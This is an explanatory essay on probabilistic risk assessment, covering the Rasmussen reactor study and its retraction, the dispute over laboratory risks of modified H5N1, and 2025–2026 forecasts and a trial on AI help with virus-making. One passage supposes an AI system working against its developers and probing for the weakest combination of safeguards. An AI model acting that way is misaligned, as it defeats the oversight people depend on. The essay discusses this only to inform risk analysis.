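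In 1972 the AEC appointed Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a more rigorous study. Sixty people worked on it over three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. It was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method for computing the probability of an accident from the the failure probabilities of individual parts and the sequences of failures that lead to the accident.

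Commercial reactors of the kind Rasmussen studied had then run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was too short to establish that the risk was very low. Even if each reactor had a 1-in-67 chance of melting fuel every year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 200 reactor-years without a melt, so anyone defending a much lower figure needed a model.

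### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and it melts if nothing cools it. An event tree begins with a failure, such as a broken pipe that lets the cooling water escape, and branches at each safety system that then has to work. Rasmussen's simplified tree has four: electric power, emergency cooling, equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each can work or fail, which gives 16 paths. Many of these paths make no sense, because the other systems can't run without electricity. The analyst deletes them, which leaves seven.

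The example below uses invented round numbers and leaves out the containment building. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Electric power then fails one time in 1,000. If there is power, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and if cooling fails, the removal equipment fails one time in 10.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Per million reactor-years | Does the core melt? |
|---|---|---|---|
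| Power and cooling work | 1/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 99/100 | 989 | No |
| Cooling fails, removal works | 1/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | 9 | Yes |
| Cooling and removal fail | 1/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 | Yes, with a larger release |
| Power fails | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 | Yes, with a larger release |

The three paths to a melt add up to 11 per million reactor-years, or about 1 in 91,000 a year.

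Each probability depends on what has already gone wrong. If a pipe break damages the emergency cooling often enough that it fails one time in 10, the total rises from 11 to about 101. Rasmussen's team found a real example, in which pieces of a coolant pump's flywheel could fly off after a pipe break and disable the emergency cooling. Failures in which one event disables several safeguards are called common-cause failures, and an analyst who misses them can get a total that is far too low. Earlier studies of engineered systems had produced failure probabilities so small that they contradicted experience.

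Whole safety systems fail too rarely for anyone to count the failures, so the team used a second diagram, the fault tree, to work backward from each failure to its causes. For example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails. If each fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail. The team continued in this way down to individual valves, wires and operator mistakes. It took many of its failure rates from conventional power stations and chemical plants, and the uncertainty range for a single rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100.

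### One report, several probabilities

Rasmussen's team estimated a 1-in-20,000 chance per reactor per year that the core would melt. For the 100 reactors it expected the country to have by about 1980, that meant a 1-in-200 chance of a melt somewhere each year. The team thought most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and noted that a meteor was equally likely to do so.

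The executive summary compared reactors with everyday hazards:

| Cause of death | Individual's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The reactor figure covers only people who would die soon after an accident, and the summary estimates later cancer deaths separately. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it estimates 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Over thirty years, that would be about 5,000 deaths. The team expected these deaths to be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths that would normally occur each year in the same population.

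The report was therefore easy to cite selectively. A supporter of nuclear power could quote 1 in 5 billion and an opponent 1 in 200, and both would be quoting it accurately.

### Reassurance and retraction

The NRC chose the reassuring figures for its press release of October 30, 1975, which gave the 1-in-5-billion chance and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. According to a later history by the NRC, some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the study team presented its very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data supported.

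Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had claimed that its accident probabilities were right to within about a factor of five.

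The reviewers found errors in both directions. Poor treatment of common-cause failures probably made the estimate too low. But the team also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would tend to make the estimate too high. Operators had improvised in March 1975, when a fire damaged the controls at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts couldn't check them properly.

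Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by operating experience. After 200 reactor-years, that limit was about 1 in 67, and the study's figure was some 300 times lower. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more confident in the study's figures than either. Its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argues that they were too low by a factor of less than four, if at all, and were more likely too high.

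The NRC agreed with the reviewers. In a statement dated January 18, 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but they could still use its method to compare accident sequences.

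Withdrawing the number caused problems of its own. *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television broadcast that month, opened by saying that opponents of nuclear energy had received "a psychological boost". Lewis explained on the program that the study had understated the uncertainty and not necessarily the risk, which viewers could easily miss. Four days after the withdrawal, Commissioner Gilinsky (1979) asked his colleagues, in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, to publish their basis for licensing reactors at all. He expected it to rely heavily on the safety record and the NRC's reviews of plant designs. The agency had apparently damaged its credibility by promoting a figure that it mostly didn't need for licensing decisions.

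### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the withdrawal, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity got out.

Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks deserved more attention than large ones. At the Surry plant in Virginia, one of two plants analyzed, the team expected holes between half an inch and two inches across to cause about 20 core melts per million reactor-years, compared with about 3 for holes wider than six inches. Large breaks are harder to cope with, but small ones are ten times as common, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation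 did not adequately reflect what the team had learned about small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error.

The accident supports the ranking of causes better than it supports the total, although small leaks and human error are broad categories and this was only one accident. The ranking also had gaps. Before the Browns Ferry fire, the team had judged that fires were unlikely to matter. After analyzing the fire, it concluded that fires might add about a fifth to the probability of a core melt, which it considered within the margin of error. A 1982 NRC study identified the 52 most significant events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that Three Mile Island came first and Browns Ferry second. A cause that analysts leave out of their trees is missing from the ranking as well as from the total.

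### Predicted and observed melts

A month before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's chairman told a House subcommittee that licensed commercial reactors in the United States had operated for about 440 reactor-years (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, 1979). At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in that time was 0.02. The accident counts as a melt under the study's rule, because the team assumed that a core either melted completely or didn't melt at all.

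The comparison depends heavily on what one counts. The reactor-year totals for 2026 in this table are rough:

| Record | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | 1 | 440 | 1 in 440 | 0.02 |
| United States, up to 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| World, counting accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
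| World, counting reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

The first row stops the count at the moment of the accident, which inflates the rate and makes the study look worst. Up to 2026 the American rate is four times the prediction, within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed. However, a single melt provides little evidence about the true rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000, so the record is compatible with both the study's figure and one twenty times higher.

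The world totals also include Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, so the total depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. Some people would leave out Chernobyl because Rasmussen never analyzed its Soviet design. Others would add partial meltdowns at early or experimental reactors. Operators also changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so the later record is a poor test of a forecast about the plants of 1975.

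### The method's return

The Three Mile Island accident revived interest in the method. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, a kind of limit that some people now propose for AI. Under one goal, a nearby resident's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Using the accident rates in Rasmussen's summary, that limit is about 1 in 1.6 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses specific to its plant, and most did so with a probabilistic assessment. In a 1995 policy statement, the agency committed to using such assessments in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional engineering rules.

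The NRC now says it combines quantitative probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment. It has also become more careful about very small numbers. In a later study of five plants, it cautioned readers about any estimate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysts might have overlooked some causes. That study included failures that were less well recognized in 1975, such as leaking coolant pump seals. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still objects that plant assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do.

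### What the total and the ranking were good for

Some of the most useful results in the study didn't depend on an accurate estimate of total risk. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the high-pressure cooling water from pipes that couldn't withstand the pressure. One valve could fail without anybody noticing, and if the second then failed, water and radioactive material would escape outside the containment building. Rasmussen's team expected this to happen about 4 times per million reactor-years and found that it dominated the risk of large releases. Testing the valves separately each month would make such an accident about 20 times less likely. A monthly test is cheap, so an operator could reasonably adopt it even if every probability in the study was wrong by a factor of ten.

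Whether an expensive safety measure is worth buying does depend on the total probability of a melt. Suppose a melt costs $10 billion and a new system would prevent half of all melts for $1 million a year per reactor. At 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the system saves an expected $250,000 a year and isn't worth buying. At 1 in 4,000, it saves $1.25 million a year and is worth buying. Those two rates differ by a factor of five, which is the uncertainty Rasmussen's team claimed, and Lewis and colleagues thought the real uncertainty was larger. A regulator can't avoid this problem by ranking causes, because a ranking shows which danger to tackle first but not how much to spend on it.

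An AI researcher would struggle to produce either result as well as Rasmussen's team did. The team had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records for the parts of an AI system. It could also study two plants and apply the results to 100, since reactors keep the same basic design for decades. Even so, the ranking of dangers differed between the two plants. Pipe breaks hardly mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the main dangers were failures to shut the reactor down or to remove heat afterward. AI developers replace their models within months, so a ranking could be out of date before a regulator acted on it. The NRC can also require a plant to submit an analysis as a condition of its license, while an outside AI researcher may depend on what a company chooses to share.

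A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so the team could start from that event and search for everything that might cause it. Researchers know of no single event that would have to occur in every AI catastrophe. The team left sabotage out of its estimates because it found no convincing way to calculate the probability. A person using AI to cause mass deaths, or an AI system working against its developers, would be more like a saboteur than an equipment failure. Such an adversary could look for the weakest combination of safeguards, so multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would underestimate the danger.

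For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts still use the method to work out how an accident could unfold, but state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what they could not. An AI researcher could do this for a regulator by laying out, for example, the steps from a stolen model to an attack on a power grid. She might have test results for how often a monitoring system catches the attack, but no data on how often someone steals the model. She could give the first probability and leave the second blank.

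## Estimates of man-made pandemics in 2014 and 2025

Leaving an unknown probability blank is honest, but anyone calculating the overall risk of an accident has to estimate it. In 2014 and 2015, scientists who disagreed about whether a laboratory accident could start an influenza pandemic estimated every probability, and their figures for the overall risk differed by a factor of about 40 million. A decade later, forecasters estimated the risk of a man-made epidemic under stated conditions, such as AI reaching a certain capability or governments requiring certain safeguards. Those estimates are also guesses, but an agency can use them to calculate how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

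### The risk of a laboratory accident

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. By 2012, two research groups had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the groups at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Scientists call this kind of work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability. Supporters hoped it would help health agencies recognize dangerous natural strains and prepare vaccines, while critics feared that a modified virus would escape. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause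 the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of such experiments, starting from a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in high-containment laboratories in the United States. Ten such laboratories working for a decade add up to 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Simple models of contagion put the chance that one infected person would start an outbreak at between 5 and 60 percent. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted an impartial, quantitative assessment of risks and benefits before the experiments continued, although they already expected it to show that the risks were unjustifiable.

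In December 2014, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby called for a moratorium in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the infection rate by the chance of spread and the number of deaths a pandemic would cause. They also sent the article to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, and it appears in NSABB's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014). Fouchier later listed the inputs that this article and a few related ones had used. The bottom row here is the product of the others:

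| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's people who catch the virus | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| World population | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 1,700 | about 1.9 million |

The estimates of expected deaths vary by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because nobody knew how deadly a modified virus would be in people. Even the lowest estimate, 1,700 expected deaths a year from a single laboratory, amounts to an annual loss of $17 billion if each death is valued at $10 million.

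### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures came from ordinary laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. He recalculated the risk for the Erasmus facility, where ten people had access, and concluded that an infection would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

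Fouchier reached this result in seven steps, each of which makes the risk smaller. Comparing his figures with the 0.2 percent infection rate and the 5 to 60 percent chance of spread shows how much each step contributes:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, per worker | 14 | None reported in 70,000 worker-years |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
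| Vaccinate staff | 3 | Vaccine efficacy of 65% in healthy adults |
| Give antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drug efficacy of 80% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption, citing weaker spread in ferrets |
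| All seven | about 40 million | |

The first four adjustments reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the other three reduce the chance that it spreads by a factor of 20,000. Both sides started from the same US records and neither disputed the multiplication, so the whole gap between their estimates comes from Fouchier's adjustments to those records.

*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) disputes nearly every row. American laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, four of them in high-containment laboratories, and none involved a virus. Fouchier therefore put the rate of viral infections below one in 70,000 worker-years. But as with the early reactors, a record without accidents only sets an upper limit on the rate. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 0.15 percent a year,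 close to the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace. Laboratories in other countries had reported viral infections.

Counting workers makes the problem worse, because the 70,000 worker-years include everyone with permission to enter, even those who rarely did. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer to use the record of a US government institute whose laboratories had three known infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, that is an annual infection risk of about 1 percent, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

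Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factor of 10 for better equipment arbitrary and make a similar criticism of the factor of 100 for quarantine. They think vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker spreads by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, not 100. They also accuse Fouchier of double counting, since many of the workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, and some caught infections anyway. If Fouchier dropped the factors for equipment and quarantine and accepted a factor of 8 for vaccines and drugs, the gap would shrink from 40 million to about 3,000. The remaining disagreement is still large, but three round numbers account for most of the original gap.

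Several of Fouchier's safeguards also depend on somebody noticing the exposure, which creates the same common-cause problem as in the reactor study. Drugs and quarantine together divide the risk by 500 in Fouchier's calculation. If one exposure in 20 goes unnoticed, they divide it by only about 19, however well they work the rest of the time. This is a realistic worry, because in three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, mistakenly believing it was harmless. The secure laboratory's precautions can't protect people in the laboratory that receives such material.

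The most general objection is that the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning fails, and that if it does, the true risk is 0.01 percent a year, the lowest in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then at least one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's upper figure of one in 33 billion. Nobody could be confident enough in seven rough adjustments to defend a probability that low.

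The higher figures may still be wrong. Fouchier had a good argument that a laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff is safer than the average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for such measures, but they left the amount to impartial assessors. Neither side was a neutral source for the missing numbers, since Fouchier disclosed that he worked in this field with public funding and held a related patent, and his opponents had already called for the research to stop.

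Fouchier also argued that natural pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years, were a far greater danger than laboratories. That rate is a risk of about 3.3 percent a year. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs, ten laboratories would add 0.1 to 1.2 percent a year, which is at most about a third of the natural risk but not trivial.

### Risks and benefits that depend on the same assumption

Fouchier's argument that the virus had adapted to ferrets also weakens the case for the research. The experiments were supposed to show which changes would make a natural virus dangerous to people. If a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, an escape is less dangerous, but the experiments are also a less reliable guide to those changes.

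Lipsitch and Inglesby give a hypothetical example in which a quarter of the modified strains are dangerous to people and nobody knows which. The estimated risk would fall by three quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would lead health officials to respond to a virus that was harmless to people. An analyst therefore can't assume that ferrets are a poor guide to danger in people when calculating the risk and a good guide when calculating the benefit.

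Later evidence suggests that ferrets are a useful but imperfect guide to how influenza spreads in humans. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) found that the rate of spread between ferrets explains 66 percent of the variation in human spread between types of influenza. Each experiment used too few animals to support firm conclusions about any one virus. The correlation helps in judging the benefits, but it could hardly settle the argument about risk, since adaptation to ferrets accounted for a factor of only 2 in the 40-million-fold gap between the risk estimates.

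The size of that gap mattered to regulators. Fouchier also rejected the high death tolls, but even with the highest, about 1.6 billion, his probability implies an expected loss of less than $500,000 a year. The research could easily be worth more than that, but it would need enormous health benefits to justify the expected loss of $17 billion a year implied by the other side's lowest inputs. An official weighing costs against benefits therefore had to decide whose inputs to believe or find another way to proceed.

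### The Gryphon assessment

The US government had paused new funding for some of these experiments on October 17, 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby's article appeared. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government asked NSABB to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and then to recommend how to evaluate proposed experiments. NSABB unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) on May 5, 2015. According to NSABB's *Working Group Draft Report* (2016), the National Institutes of Health hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to carry out an independent assessment and commissioned a separate ethical analysis.

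Gryphon's work took eight months. Rocco Casagrande, who led it, presented it to the board in January 2016. His slides, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describe a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of theft and deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. All three were comparative, with Gryphon estimating how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of the natural one.

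This produced a relative risk, such as "ten times as dangerous as the natural strain", whereas Lipsitch and Fouchier had argued about absolute risks. Gryphon later explained that it had to use relative risks because too much basic information about laboratory safety was missing. It thought research could supply most of this information.

A relative risk avoids much of the 2014 dispute between Fouchier and his critics because it doesn't require several of the figures they couldn't agree on. If the same laboratory handles both viruses, its infection rate applies to both and cancels out of the comparison, so an assessor doesn't need to know whether the rate is 0.2 percent a year or a two-thousandth of that. The cancellation isn't perfect, because a vaccine or drug may work less well against the modified virus.

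Relative risk alone can't show whether an experiment is worth doing. Suppose a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as the natural one. If the natural virus has a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a pandemic from that laboratory, the experiment adds nine chances in a million. If the natural virus has a one-in-10,000 chance, the experiment adds nine in 10,000. For a pandemic that killed 17 million people, the expected loss from the added risk would be about $1.5 billion a year in the first case and $150 billion in the second. Gryphon's method, like Rasmussen's ranking, could set priorities, but deciding whether to fund an experiment still required either an estimate of absolute risk or a judgment in words.

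Outside experts had little time to check the work. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents because Klotz had less than a month to read a thousand pages before the board's deadline for comments. He could base his own analysis largely on Gryphon's numbers because the inputs were published. An assessor who publishes inputs but declines to give a total should expect readers to use those inputs in their own analyses.

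### Rules without a probability

At the January meeting, board members discussed which experiments were most concerning and whether Gryphon had overstated or understated any risks or benefits, according to the questions in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016). They met again on May 24 to complete their recommendations (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016).

The board recommended that the government lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing and managing the risks. The Department of Health and Human Services did so in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the new framework, which set criteria for funding experiments that enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen must be "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people, among other things. These definitions contain no probability of an accident and no expected number of deaths.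 Reviewers could disagree about what "likely" means, but could apply the definitions without choosing between estimates of 0.01 percent a year and one in 33 billion.

The estimates probably didn't decide the outcome, since a review system is a reasonable response to almost any risk between the two extremes. But Lipsitch and Galvani had asked for a quantitative assessment in May 2014, and the government commissioned one, although nothing shows that their request was the reason. Disputes over particular inputs also revealed missing data, such as infection records broken down by type of laboratory, which Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish.

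According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, critics put the burden of proof on those who want to create new potential pandemic pathogens, holding that the work is unjustified unless an objective quantitative analysis shows otherwise. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the state, which they think should have to justify a restriction. A scientist who accepts the critics' rule needs to show only that the risk might be high, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's rule requires showing that it is high, which an estimate ranging over several orders of magnitude can't do.

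By 2020 the critics were asking mainly for better procedures. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch recommended that the government publish its reviews in advance, have senior officials sign off on approvals and work toward a common international approach. An official could adopt all of these recommendations without accepting any estimate of the risk.

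### Forecasts with conditions attached

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI might increase the risk of man-made epidemics. Biologists worried that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help people without training make a dangerous virus. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then repeated the estimate under different assumptions about AI and safeguards.

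The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk of a man-made epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

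Under the combined safeguards, developers would have to keep the most advanced models proprietary and stop users from getting around the models' restrictions, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These answers show how much safeguards would reduce risk, which a cost-benefit analysis needs and an extinction survey lacks. In these estimates, with AI capability held constant, the safeguards lower the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, or by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million a death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a $1 trillion loss, so the reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $2 billion a year, like the example rule used throughout, the net gain would be $6.5 billion a year.

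The subtraction is valid only if both estimates are made under the same condition. The abstract of the full study lists 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 percent but leaves out that the last two come from different scenarios. A reader who subtracted 0.4 from 1.5 would get 1.1 percentage points and overstate the benefit by nearly 30 percent. The mistake wouldn't change the decision here, but it could for a more expensive rule.

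An official also has to judge how likely AI is to reach the stated capability. The package must lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points to break even. If it helps only when AI reaches that capability, the chance of that must be at least 24 percent for the benefits to cover the cost. Whether AI will reach the capability is a narrower question than whether it will cause a catastrophe, and researchers can collect evidence on it. The condition about safeguards is harder to check. The forecasters assumed that several governments would act and that the measures would work roughly as intended, so an agency that proposed only one part of the package couldn't claim the whole reduction.

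The death toll is another weak point, because 100,000 is a minimum. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, modeled the same danger separately in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also performs well in a study of how an attack might be carried out. The annual chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic then rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. GovAI equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

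Dividing 10,000 deaths by the extra half a percentage point gives an average of 2 million deaths per epidemic, twenty times the minimum in the institute's question. At that average, the safeguards in the institute's study would be worth about $170 billion a year. The two studies give similar probabilities, and a review by experts and forecasters found median ranges close to GovAI's, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain. A better estimate of the severity of such an epidemic would therefore help an agency more than another survey of its probability.

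### A condition that AI had already met

Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Anyone who took the conditional forecast literally should have raised their estimate of the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent that spring.

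After August 2025, the institute surveyed a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the probability of a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the panel had changed and the new definition was slightly broader, also including outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. It still suggests that forecasters don't simply move to the conditional figure when the condition comes true.

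One explanation is that people who imagined AI beating virologists after 2030 also imagined other changes, such as tools that made laboratory work easier. When the test result came years early, those changes hadn't happened. A test score is easy to verify, so it is attractive as a condition in a forecast or a rule, but forecasters may treat it as a sign of other changes. An agency that relied on the 1.5 percent figure would have to ask whether an AI with high scores helps someone in a laboratory.

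### The trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that addressed that question directly. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

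The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial provides little evidence about the relative effect of AI because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

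Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, AI appeared to make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial gives much better evidence of the absolute success rate. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for such participants is unlikely to be above about 13 percent. The institute's 1.25 percent forecast assumed that AI would enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the AI models of mid-2025 clearly fell far short of that for these novices in eight weeks. The trial tasks were also easier in some ways than a real project, because participants got a working laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete process.

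These models included o3, which had matched the virologists. A model could therefore meet the condition for the 1.5 percent forecast and still fall far short of the condition for the 1.25 percent forecast. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The forecast was about what would happen if AI gave people the ability, and the trial showed that it hadn't yet, so none of this refutes the forecast. The trial tested only beginners, so it didn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skills are improving. By the autumn of 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old.

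### What the forecasters did with the result

The same panel of 77 had predicted the trial's outcome before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with the results:

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
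| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After underestimating how soon AI would pass the virology test, forecasters overestimated how much it would help beginners. Correcting both forecasts for pessimism, or both for optimism, would have made one of them worse.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the trial results and reconsidered the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell modestly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A large change would have been surprising, because the trial concerned one obstacle among many and the 0.3 percent included accidents and attacks unrelated to AI. The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial result and to the forecasters having seen one another's answers, but only the trial result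 is new evidence about the risk.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. The answers allow a rough test of the example rule. Suppose it costs $2 billion a year and removes nine-tenths of whatever risk AI adds, which is about what the experts in the earlier study expected of the full package of safeguards:

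| Success rate with AI in a new trial | Annual outbreak risk | Risk added by AI | Net benefit of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | about 0 | −$2 billion |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.4 points | +$1.6 billion |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1 point | +$7 billion |

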